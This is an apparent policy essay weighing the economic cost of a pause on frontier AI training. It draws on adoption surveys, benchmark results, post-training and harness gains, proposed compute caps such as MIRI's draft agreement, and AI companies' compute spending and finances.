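The best way to separate the explanations would be to change one thing at a time. If firms gain much more after reorganising while using the same model, their organisation was the obstacle, but if they gain much more in the weeks after a model upgrade, with nothing else changed, the obstacle was the model.

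McKinsey's data offer something close to the first comparison. In the study by Tinkoff and colleagues, nearly three-quarters of the high performers had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of the others. McKinsey concludes that the limiting factor is increasingly an organisation's ability to absorb change. That may be right, but McKinsey's consultants help companies reorganise, which gives them a reason to think so. The cause could also run the other way, since firms whose work suits current models have more reason to redesign around them.

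The evidence for the second comparison is mostly anecdotal. Pawel Jozefiak's *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex* (2026) describes three releases in twelve months that changed what he could do. With the first, Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding tool, "a whole category of things I had written off became possible". With Fable 5, in June 2026, he rarely had to fix the output. The third, GPT-6 Astra, was far better at operating his computer. He didn't need a committee's approval to use new models, so his experience is consistent with the unreliable-model explanation. But in his setup, the strongest model directs smaller ones that do much of the work.

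The flat profit figures, however, are moderate evidence that organisations are a larger obstacle than weak models, at least for the models of early 2026. Models became much more capable between McKinsey's 2025 and 2026 surveys, yet the share of respondents reporting an effect on profits didn't change. If weak models had been the main obstacle, that share should have risen at least somewhat. But profits usually lag behind use, and the 2026 survey closed on 8 June, so it didn't cover Fable 5 or later models.

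### Current models on real work

Tests on real work can show how much of it existing models cannot yet do. Standard benchmarks measure this poorly, because their designers often choose tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, therefore built a set of tasks from its own staff's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. It judged the results as it would judge an employee's.

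In February, an Epoch researcher tried to automate his own job, and the AI failed every task. By October, the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent on an expanded set of tasks (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, Epoch tested six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met its standard for an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

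These results fit both explanations. Models that fall short of an employee's standard aren't ready to replace one, however well a firm reorganises, and they were improving so fast that a pause in February would have given up a lot of progress. But an assistant that gets two-thirds of the way through a research plan is already valuable to someone who can finish it. Epoch's work is also harder to automate than much office work, and its staff know AI far better than most people, so they can probably get more out of a model.

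OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page describes a narrower test, OSWorld 2.0, in which a model operates a computer. Astra scored 72.6 per cent at roughly 40 minutes a task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7 per cent at roughly 75 minutes. Firms would like to hand over dull work such as updating customer records, but for most of them a model that fails more than a quarter of the time would be useless without checks. The test's harder tasks probably make the problem look worse than it would be for routine work. Still, the *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), had reported in February that models could answer expert-level science questions but struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows.

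Better models seem to matter much more for some tasks than for others. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks already can't justify paying for Fable 5.2, "much less Fable 7". Their benchmark has 206 tasks from fields where they think frontier models are most valuable, such as chip design, cybersecurity, biology, law and software engineering. They deliberately left out government and real estate. Yet real estate is one of the industries where British firms use AI most, which suggests that a great deal of useful adoption doesn't need frontier models.

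Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that the new model is not appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, but is the one to use for difficult, complex or long tasks.

Slow organisations probably explain most of the unused value in ordinary office work, while unreliable or insufficiently capable models probably explain more of it in research, engineering and long unsupervised jobs. Nobody has measured how much of the total value each cause accounts for. Those shares matter more than the number of tasks each cause affects, because one new drug or chip design could be worth more than a very large number of better-written emails.

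### The record since GPT-4

The years since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 provide a rough test of whether organisations or models limit the use of AI. If organisations were the only limit, firms should have kept adopting AI at about the same pace whatever the newest model could do, whereas if models were the limit, use should have risen sharply when better ones came out.

The Census figures fit the first pattern surprisingly well. On an S-shaped curve like the one in the previous section, the odds of adoption (users divided by non-users) grow at a constant rate. From September 2023 to late 2025, reported use rose from 3.7 to about 10 per cent, which means the odds grew at a continuous rate of about 0.5 a year. Under the broader question, use rose from 17.3 per cent in November 2025 to 24.6 per cent by early October 2026, and the odds again grew at about 0.5 a year, which happens to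 be the rate in the illustrative curve too. Firms did not take up AI any faster over this period, even though models went from answering questions to completing long pieces of work by themselves.

Most of the last year's rise, however, came in the five months after early May, when use was still no higher than 20 per cent. During those months, Anthropic released Fable 5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. One summer is too little to show that the new models caused the rise, but the timing is consistent with the second pattern.

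The share of firms paying for AI in Ramp's payment records jumped in the months after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 and has risen steadily since, according to the FRED Blog. OpenAI's share surged in early 2023, kept rising through most of 2025 and then levelled off. Anthropic's share accelerated sharply in early 2026, and the company became the most widely paid-for provider that Ramp tracks. Perhaps better models have more influence on which company a firm pays than on whether it pays for AI at all.

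But these records count customers, not how much each customer uses, and new models seem to have made a large difference to usage. Among McKinsey's respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, the share who reported scaling AI agents rose from 27 to 40 per cent in a year. Nearly a third of all respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build the same thing with coding agents. Michael Chui, who co-wrote the survey, adds that the price of a token, the small unit of text by which providers charge, has fallen, but the number of tokens used has grown faster. The heavy spending goes on agentic software development and complex reasoning, which benefit most from frontier models. GPT-4 could have done very little of this because, as Amodei observed, the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents.

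Monthly revenue from each model would be a better test, but AI companies don't appear to publish it. On the available evidence, the number of users seems to have grown at the pace at which organisations adopt the models, while the most intensive and expensive uses arrived with new models.

Even the steady part of the record can't show that a freeze would have been harmless, because almost nobody stayed on GPT-4, and firms that first tried AI in 2025 used that year's models. If GPT-4 had remained the best model available, adoption might have continued along the same curve, or it might have levelled off at 10 per cent once the firms that could use it had adopted it. Small businesses hardly increased their number of tools during three years of rapid progress, which is some evidence that better models don't automatically deepen use, but much weaker evidence on whether worse models would have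 been enough.

### Dean Ball's objection

In July 2026 Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the White House in 2025, objected that people have wrongly called models "good enough" ever since GPT-4. Anyone who now proposes stopping at the current level because the economy will take years to make full use of it is repeating a prediction that has repeatedly been wrong.

The objection is strong. The 2023 letter proposed stopping at GPT-4 for six months, and Yudkowsky proposed stopping there for good. If the world had stopped there, it would have spent the past three years without useful coding agents. Few people who thought GPT-4 was good enough would have named those agents as something they were giving up. Jozefiak had given up on a whole category of uses until a new model made them possible. People judge whether a model is good enough by the jobs they already have in mind, and better models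 keep adding new ones.

A model can only be good enough for particular work over a particular period, and today's models are good enough for more work than those of 2023 were. GPT-4 needed close supervision even for fairly short jobs, so nearly everyone who used it for work stood to gain from its successor. Mowshowitz found that the newest models offer little over the ones before them for much everyday work, as did Kan and colleagues. Mollick thinks models that were already available in September can reliably do weeks of human work with proper guidance. The claim that existing models are good enough could therefore be right about Fable 5.2 even though it was wrong about GPT-4.

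The harvest argument also does not require existing models to be good enough for everything, as long as newer ones would add little during the pause. That might be true for a year or two, even if the newer models later turned out to be very important.

The reply is much less convincing for a long pause, or for work at the edge of what models can do. Nobody can sensibly estimate the value of what the models of 2029 would make possible, just as nobody in 2023 could have done so for later coding agents. For that work, Ball's record of failed predictions is probably a better guide than any survey of how people use existing models.

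## How far a model can be improved without new frontier training

The earlier algebra kept K, the value existing models could yield, constant during a pause. But developers can raise K without training a new base model. They can train an existing one further, build better software around it, let it work longer on each answer, or make answers cheaper. Some of these gains are large enough to complicate the idea of a pause.

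### Training an old base model further

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples from one field, which shifts its parameters towards that field's facts and conventions. A firm that fine-tunes a model doesn't have to gather a full training set, employ machine-learning experts or pay for a long training run from scratch, as Uptime Institute's *Advances in fine-tuning reduce total volume of AI training* (2026) points out.

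Cursor, which makes a programming tool, built Composer 2 by further training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor research team, 2026) describes how Cursor first continued the original kind of training on a large collection of mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on many realistic programming tasks.

The table gives percentage scores in Cursor's own harness, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for comparison. Terminal-Bench measures how well a model completes tasks through a computer's command line, and the other two tests cover software engineering.

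| | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 | 63.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 | 66.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 | 76.8 |

The gain is largest on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' work and most resembles the training. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the gain may be close to zero, since Moonshot reports a score of 73.0 for Kimi K2.5 in a different harness.

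These scores reflect the combined effect of both stages, but an experiment on a smaller model suggests how the stages interact. The team gave copies of that model three amounts of extra training on code, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The copies that had become better at predicting code also received higher rewards during reinforcement learning. Specialist data therefore seems to make reinforcement learning more productive, as well as being useful by itself.

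Cursor built Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, on the same base but used 25 times as many synthetic tasks, according to its *Introducing Composer 2.5*. In one type of task, an AI agent removes a feature from a working program, the model has to rebuild it, and the program's existing tests check the result. On a harder version of CursorBench, the score rose from 52.2 to 63.2 per cent, about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.7. On Terminal-Bench, Composer 2.5 also matched Opus 4.7 but was 13 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Cursor says 85 per cent of the model's total computation was used after the base was trained, so the additional training took nearly six times as much computation as the base.

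Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. They can test this by letting the model try each task many times and counting the tasks it solves at least once. If only reliability improves, the average score rises but this count doesn't. Cursor's research team found that both rose during Composer 2's training, which suggests that the model gained some new abilities.

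Another coding model provides similar evidence. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) argues that the main bottleneck for coding agents is training infrastructure, not model size. Some of the work on the model was mundane, such as cutting the rate of wrong feedback from the test environment from roughly 16 per cent to below 2 per cent. The model ranked second to Opus 4.8 at engineering work on whole code repositories.

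However, both cases show a model catching up with the frontier, which is probably easier than advancing it. The leading companies already post-train their models heavily. Developers also train small "student" models on worked reasoning extracted from large "teacher" models (Martens, 2025), but the best model has no stronger model to learn from. Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with ten times the total computation, so it evidently doesn't expect the old base model to be enough.

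### Better harnesses

*Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a small model that did much better with an improved harness. The model had to answer a question that depended on who produced the film *Blow Out*. Its basic harness searched twice with the same question and never reached the producer's article in 128 attempts. The improved harness used the name it had just found as the next search term. The same model then reached the article in 125 of 128 attempts and answered correctly in 122.

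Larger tests also show wide differences between harnesses. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) ran one model on Terminal-Bench tasks in five off-the-shelf harnesses, and its score ranged from 33 to 61 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for the bare starting program. *MemoHarness* (2026) tested a system that learns from earlier runs. With GPT-5.3-Codex, it reached 80.6 per cent, 8.4 points above OpenAI's specialised Codex harness.

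AI can also write harnesses. In *Meta-Harness* (2026), an automated search raised the score of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, from 29.8 per cent in a plain harness to 37.6 per cent. But the best existing alternative had already reached 35.5 per cent, and the search used the same 89 tasks as the final test, which probably inflated the result.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, makes the strongest claim about how much harnesses matter. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in late November 2025, and many people date the arrival of useful coding agents to that winter. Thompson argued a few months later that Opus 4.5 was compelling because of changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, rather than the model release itself. If he is right, a pause just before Opus 4.5 might have held programmers back much less than it seems.

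In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) has since wavered on whether the best harnesses have to come from the companies that make the models. He had built one himself, with difficulty, and Microsoft had replaced Anthropic's harness with its own, which works with several companies' models. If the best harnesses can come from elsewhere, firms could keep improving them during a pause without much help from AI developers, which supports the harvest argument.

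But Thompson offers no measurement, and the changes to Claude Code might have done little for a weaker model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, compared public Terminal-Bench results and found that the model and the harness both had large effects. Within a given harness, newer generations of models often raised the share of tasks solved by more than 10 per cent. In Claude Code, Opus 4.5 scored 52.1 per cent and its successor, Opus 4.6, scored 58.0, according to figures collected by Cursor's research team. Anthropic reported 59.8 for Opus 4.5 in its own test set-up. The change of set-up therefore made at least as much difference as the new model, although settings other than the harness may have differed too.

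Harnesses help less with hard problems. Kim and colleagues compared a 20-billion-parameter model in an optimised harness with a 120-billion-parameter model in a basic one. On a test of predicting legal charges, the smaller model scored 16 points higher when each had one attempt per case. With 64 attempts, the larger model solved 60 per cent of the cases at least once and the smaller one solved 56 per cent. Most of the harness's benefit came from cases the small model could already get right some of the time. In the experiments where tasks had difficulty ratings, no optimised harness beat the stronger alternative on the hard tasks, whether that was a larger model or the same model reasoning for longer.

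The value lost in a pause depends on the type of work. Harnesses seem good at making a model reliable at work it can only partly do, which is what many offices need. They look like a much poorer substitute for new models in research, where the value lies in problems that current models can't solve at all.

### Longer thinking and cheaper answers

Most recent models can reason at length before they answer, and the user or provider can choose how long. Cursor reports that on the harder CursorBench, GPT-5.5 scored 59.2 per cent at its default setting and 64.3 at its highest, while Opus 4.7 rose from 61.6 to 64.8. These gains are useful and require no training, but they are far smaller than those Cursor got from reinforcement learning.

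Another way to spend more computation is to make several attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 20 per cent chance of success, ten independent attempts give an 89 per cent chance of at least one success. In practice the attempts are not independent, because a model tends to fail the same tasks in the same way. The small model in the legal test still failed 44 per cent of the cases after 64 attempts. Where automatic tests can't identify the right answer, someone also has to check many attempts instead of one.

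Cheaper serving makes a model worth using for more jobs, though it doesn't make the model more capable. One common method adds small layers that predict the next few tokens, which the full model then checks all at once. This is faster than generating the tokens one at a time. Cursor's research team trained such layers for Composer 2. Providers can also cut costs by storing numbers less precisely and reusing earlier calculations.

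Providers rarely publish their serving costs, and their prices are only a rough guide to them. Cursor charges six times as much for a fast version of Composer 2.5 as for the standard version, although the two are equally capable. The difference reflects what customers will pay for speed more than it reflects efficiency. If a provider could halve its costs, customers could afford twice as many attempts for the same money, or use a strong model for work where only a weak one is currently worth the price.

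### A cheaper pause that pauses less

All of these methods make a pause easier to tolerate, but they also let AI keep improving during it. If they raised K by 15 per cent a year during a pause, compared with 30 per cent without one, K would be about 201 after five years instead of 371. If people absorbed new capability at once, they would lose 46 per cent of the value they could have had, instead of the 73 per cent in the earlier calculation. But if the danger from AI grew along with K, it would still grow about half as fast as without a pause, so the agreement would in effect be pacing AI progress, even if it was called a pause.

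The dilemma is less severe where training can improve a useful ability without much improving a dangerous one. Training a model on contracts, for example, makes it more useful to lawyers but not much better at designing its successor. Programming is harder to deal with because it's one of the most valuable things AI does, but AI research and hacking depend on the same skill. Banning training like Composer 2.5's would give up real economic value, while exempting it would leave open one of the most likely routes to AI that builds better AI.

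A pause also needs to limit large-scale reinforcement learning. If Cursor can use nearly six times as much computation on further training as went into training the base model, a leading company could presumably do the same with a frontier base model, and a pause on pretraining alone would not prevent this.

### Where adaptation ends

Regulators usually measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that chips perform. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per token for each parameter the model uses. If a law firm fine-tuned Kimi K2.5, which uses 32 billion parameters at a time, on 5,000 contracts of 10,000 tokens each, the training would take about 10^19 operations.

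MIRI estimates that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, took roughly 4 × 10^24 operations to train. If the base of Composer 2.5, also an open-weight model, took about as much, Cursor's figures imply about 2 × 10^25 operations of further training, some two million times as much as the law firm used. A line could easily be drawn between the two, and the difficulty is mostly with the cases in the middle.

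The simplest limit is a fixed cap on computation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, supports this approach in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. A developer can estimate the computation before a run starts, and inspectors can check it by monitoring chips. MIRI would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody knows what a model can do until it has been trained, and by then it might be too late. MIRI acknowledges that better data and algorithms can produce a stronger model with less computation, and that researchers poorly understand the effects of post-training.

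The effect of a cap also depends on what counts towards it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the computation a project uses except what went into existing open resources. For Composer 2.5, that would exclude the base model and count the other 85 per cent of the computation. This seems fair to small developers, who might otherwise exceed a cap just by downloading a large model. But a series of projects could each build on the previous one's published model without any of them reaching the cap.

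Guthmann's sketch of a pause implies a different rule, under which each team could use about 1% of a model's original training computation each year. At that rate, Cursor would have needed more than 550 years to do the additional training behind Composer 2.5. But the allowance is generous for large models. For one trained with 10^26 operations, it would be 10^24 a year, enough for a substantial round of reinforcement learning. A hundred teams that shared their results could also together use as much computation each year as the original training did. Guthmann wrote the sketch to define a question about economic cost, not to set a finished safety rule.

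A capability threshold would instead allow any amount of training as long as the result stayed below a set level, such as that of the best existing model. This would let weaker developers catch up, and would have allowed Composer 2.5. But it would be hard to enforce, as the harness results show. An inspector who tested the small model on the *Blow Out* question with its original harness would have seen 128 failures and concluded that it couldn't answer. Someone could build a better harness the day after the inspection. The rule would have to specify the harness, the number of attempts and the length of reasoning, and leave a wide margin for improvement in all of them.

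| | Law firm's fine-tuning | Training like Composer 2.5's | Much better harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 10^23 operations on post-training | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| A hundredth of the original training each year | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Nothing more capable than the best existing model | Allowed | Allowed | Depends on whether the rule covers whole systems |

A cap on computation looks like the best main rule for a pause, because inspectors could apply it before a dangerous model exists. Capability tests would still be useful for deciding where to set the cap.

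### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), published by MIRI's Technical Governance Team in November 2025, is the most detailed attempt at such rules. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, with a technical body to run inspections and update the limits. The agreement would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which might take decades.

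| Operations in one run | Training a new model | Post-training, including any further training of older models |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No oversight | No oversight |
| 10^22 to 10^23 | Approval and monitoring | Approval and monitoring |
| 10^23 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring | Banned |
| Above 10^24 | Banned | Banned |

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could perform 10^22 operations in a week but would need two years to perform 10^24. Owners of any larger cluster would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The law firm's fine-tuning would use a thousandth of the amount that triggers oversight. Composer 2.5's additional training would use more than 200 times the limit, based on the estimate above.

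The agreement would cap new models at less computation than was used to train DeepSeek-R1, so at first the best models available would be those from before the agreement. MIRI accepts that too low a limit would "leave a huge amount of value on the table", since its main aim is to prevent superintelligence rather than hold AI at today's level. But nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take, so MIRI prefers a wide margin. The margin also accounts for better training methods, which reduce the computation needed for a given capability each year.

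For runs that need approval, the developer would have to submit its code, data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run before it began, and the technical body could examine the model partway through and order a halt. The developer could use only methods on an approved list. The list is meant to exclude algorithms discovered after the agreement starts, so a developer could adapt an old model only with known methods. The technical body could also test new models and adjust the caps in response, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026).

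Under the draft, the technical body could authorise larger runs for narrow applications such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety evaluations. Research on drug discovery, materials and "robotics for specific tasks" could also continue. This would preserve some of the benefits people most fear losing, but it might not cover the general-purpose robots Barnett asked about. A specialist coding model would probably not qualify either, because better programming helps AI research.

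Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, because a cap on computation achieves little if better algorithms keep getting more capability from the same amount of it. The restrictions cover research on training methods that would greatly increase general capability or reduce the computation it needs, and on ways to spread training across unmonitored sites. They also cover the design of more efficient AI chips, and this would slow one of the main ways to make models cheaper to run.

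It is unclear whether the draft would allow work on harnesses. It does not treat prompting and similar techniques as training, because they do not change the model's parameters, but its commentary extends the research ban to advances in inference algorithms. A hospital would surely be allowed to connect a model to its records, but a laboratory might not be allowed to use AI to search for ever better general-purpose harnesses.

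The limits appear to have at least one gap, because they apply to a single run and the draft's definitions do not say whether successive runs on the same model add up. If they don't, someone with 16 chips could complete about 50 week-long runs a year without approval, which together would use five times the compute allowed for one post-training run. Negotiators could fix this by counting all the training a model has received since the agreement began.

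Reinforcement learning also makes inspection harder. Scher and colleagues suggest connecting chips with slow cables, since training in 2025 needed much faster connections than inference. But much of reinforcement learning consists of inference, because the model has to generate its attempts. Cursor's research team generated Composer 2's attempts on clusters across the United States and Europe, and sent each cluster updates of only a few gigabytes through ordinary cloud storage. The central training cluster still needed fast connections, but a distant site doing half the work could look much like one serving customers. Inspectors would have to check what the chips were computing, for example by rerunning a sample of the work, which the draft also allows.

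The draft's most doubtful assumption in 2026 is that existing models are safe to use freely. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that the models available then did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much through inference alone. They warned that if models could substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control their use as well as their training. Ten months later, Anthropic wrote that AI was doing much of the work of building AI. An agreement based on today's models would therefore probably have to limit their use in AI research, although it could still allow hospitals, law firms and most other users to use them without restriction.

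## Whether AI companies could live on serving existing models

Hospitals and law firms can keep using existing models during a pause only if someone keeps running them. The best models are run by a few companies that devote much of their computing power to research and have ordered far more chips than they use today. If these companies all stopped frontier training, they would still have the chips and have to pay their bills, but they could sell only their existing models.

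### How the companies divide their chips

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) collects the available estimates of how AI companies divide their compute. These measure spending rather than numbers of chips. OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025, while Anthropic put in about 60 per cent in 2025. Anthropic's own accounts, in the filing it made before its stock market listing, show that paying customers took at most 38 per cent of its compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 per cent in the first half of 2026. The rest includes free users and staff use of Claude as well as research. Anthropic runs its computing as a single pool, which makes it hard for outsiders to separate the final training runs from smaller experiments.

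Serving customers costs Anthropic little relative to its revenue. The company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and took in $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). If paying customers accounted for 27 per cent of that spending, serving them cost about $2.4 billion, or 15 cents per dollar of revenue. A pause would remove the need for much of the other $6.5 billion.

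Anthropic says in its filing that demand for compute has historically exceeded capacity, so it could apparently have sold more than it did. Gan infers that the company values using a chip for research above the revenue it would earn from customers. If so, a pause would take away something the company prefers to extra sales. But part of the value of research comes from staying ahead of rivals, and that part would largely disappear if the rivals paused too.

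### Rules that move chips to customers

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes using this division of chips to control the pace of AI. It begins with a simple rule that each company may use its chips only for inference for outside customers and must leave idle any that customers don't need. This amounts to a pause, since the company would have no chips left for training. An auditor would only need to check whether a chip was serving a customer, and wouldn't have to judge which research was dangerous.

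The group considers this a stopgap. Taken literally, the rule would also stop safety research that needs chips. The group would like to allow such research, but thinks regulators would struggle to tell it apart from work on capabilities. It also admits that companies could generate training data before the rule took effect and save it for later, and that their engineers could keep finding ways to make inference more efficient.

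A milder variant would require a company to use at least 70 per cent of its computing to serve customers and 25 per cent for safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for anything else. The company would have to publish the code and results of its safety work, with a few exceptions, so if it used the safety chips to improve capabilities, it would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor. The group still expects some of the safety work to improve capabilities, and models this as equivalent to using another 5 per cent of computing on them. The group would start with a safety minimum of perhaps 5 per cent and raise it once the system seemed to work. Some frontier training could continue, so this variant is pacing rather than a pause.

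A minimum for customers also gives companies a reason to disguise research as customer service. An outside firm could rent a model, use it to produce training data or practice attempts for reinforcement learning, and sell the results back to the developer. The developer could also train on records of what its customers did. The AI Futures Project would ban both, and would rely on whistleblowers and auditors with nearly as much access as employees. The second ban would also hurt customers, because developers use those records to fix faults in their products.

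In November two of the group's members published a more detailed plan. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have each company log every job on its chips, sort the jobs into categories, and publish the totals after an independent audit. Companies would then shift chips from capabilities research to other uses. Their example is hypothetical, and the rounded figures don't quite add up to 100:

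| Use of computing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

A company could cheat by hiding some of its chips, which is the main reason for the logs and the audit. Larsen and Dean admit that they can't define capabilities research precisely and that many cases are borderline. They include any work that improves capabilities at all, even if its purpose is safety. They aren't very confident in any single detail, and they hope the plan would gain about a year.

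### What the extra supply would do to prices

In that example, customers would get 2.7 times as much computing as before. A full pause from the same starting point would give them nearly four times as much, if the misuse checks grew in proportion to customer service and nothing else changed. Anthropic's accounts imply a similar figure. If paying customers now get at most 27 per cent of its computing, giving them all of it would multiply their supply by at least 3.7.

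Some of the chips would be poorly suited to inference, which would make little use of the fast connections in training clusters. Anthropic warns in its filing that if its needs changed, it could be left with unsuitable infrastructure.

The effect on revenue depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. At an elasticity of 1, a small price cut brings in just enough extra sales to leave revenue unchanged. If ε is constant and supply grows by a factor of m, the company can sell all of it only by multiplying the price by

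m^(−1/ε)

Revenue is then multiplied by m^(1 − 1/ε). The table shows how this would have affected Anthropic's finances in the third quarter of 2026, with m = 3.7. Total costs are unchanged because the company would be running the same chips.

| Elasticity | Price | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −77% | −14% | −$2.9 billion |
| 1.1 | −70% | +13% | +$1.6 billion |
| 2 | −48% | +92% | +$15.1 billion |

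Gan cites estimates that put the short-run elasticity for tokens just above one, close to the middle row. On that basis, prices would fall by more than two thirds, customers would buy nearly four times as much AI for slightly more money, and Anthropic would earn a small profit. That would strongly support the harvest argument, because cheap inference would help firms get the unused value out of existing models.

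Demand may hold up better than that. Some customers are already waiting for capacity, so the company could sell the first part of the extra supply without cutting prices. Buyers also respond more over several years than over a few months, because it takes time to find new uses for cheap tokens and build software around them. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the customers Anthropic had in September 2025 were spending about nine times as much a year later. But the models improved greatly over that year, and the previous sections suggest that the heaviest spending came with the better models.

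Many companies already think they spend too much on AI. In a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, reported in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), 40 per cent said AI had cut their costs by less than 10 per cent. Sam Altman called the concern about cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far". A large price cut would help firms whose AI works but costs too much, but it would do little for firms whose main expense is checking the output.

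The calculation also treats the industry as a single seller. If elasticity were below one, a single seller would leave some chips idle to keep prices up. Several competing companies probably couldn't do that, because each would gain by selling more while the others held back.

### Paying for chips already ordered

The two leading companies would enter a pause in very different financial condition. The figures for Anthropic come from its filing, as reported by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Those for OpenAI come from its investors, via the Chinese business outlet Yicai and 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*.

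| 2026 | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, second quarter | $11.6 billion | +$1.0 billion |
| Anthropic, third quarter | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| OpenAI, first quarter | $5.7 billion | −$9.3 billion |
| OpenAI, second quarter | $6.7 billion | −$12.3 billion |

Anthropic could probably do well for a while without selling any extra inference. It spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. About half of that, $5.0 billion, went on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones. If it had let the short-term contracts lapse and kept its customers, it would have made an operating profit of about $4.4 billion. The remaining $4.9 billion of computing would have been more than enough for paying customers, who used at most $2.7 billion's worth if their share was the same as in the first half of the year.

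OpenAI's position is much worse. Its costs in the second quarter were about $19 billion, nearly three times its revenue. If it still used half its computing for research, as in 2025, and could sell all of that to customers at current prices, its revenue would double to $13.4 billion, but it would still lose more than $5 billion a quarter. It would also have to cut costs substantially, and many of its costs are payments to suppliers. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* notes that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing.

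Because these companies obtain so much of their computing from suppliers, the fall in the value of the chips often appears in someone else's accounts. If a supplier writes off a chip over five years, it has to recover a fifth of the purchase price each year, whether the chip trains a model, answers questions or does nothing. AI companies pay for that through long contracts, which work much like debt. (Anthropic also has convertible notes, which added $21.9 billion to its reported third-quarter loss as the company's value rose, but that was an accounting charge and used no cash.)

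Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Sacra, which researches private companies, reports in its profile *Anthropic* that $69.8 billion falls due in the year after September 2026, about $447.5 billion before 2031, and nearly all the rest by 2045. Anthropic's customers have committed to far less. The company had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, and 79 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of the year came from usage, which customers can cut back.

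By a rough calculation, Anthropic has just enough money to last until the end of 2030 without any growth in revenue. Sacra estimates that its revenue had reached a rate of $80 billion a year by the end of October. If revenue stayed at that rate, and costs other than computing stayed at their third-quarter level (excluding a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations), Anthropic would take in about $340 billion and spend about $544 billion over the four and a quarter years to the end of 2030. The shortfall of roughly $204 billion is slightly less than the $213 billion or so it has available. It held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and it raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

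On paper, Anthropic could get through four years of flat revenue with almost nothing to spare, but even that small margin may not exist. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments outside the stated total, and if much of that fell due before 2031, Anthropic would run out of money. A 10 per cent fall in revenue would add $34 billion to the shortfall. But the commitments would also bring many new chips, which the company could use to sell more inference, or it could try to pass the contracts on to someone else.

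To cover its costs through 2030 without using its savings, Anthropic would need to average about $128 billion a year in revenue, 60 per cent above the October rate. That seems achievable if firms keep adopting existing models and prices hold. But the company ordered its chips on the assumption that its models would keep improving and its sales would keep growing. A pause would stop the models from improving without cancelling any of the chip orders.

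### Whether a slower frontier would suit the companies

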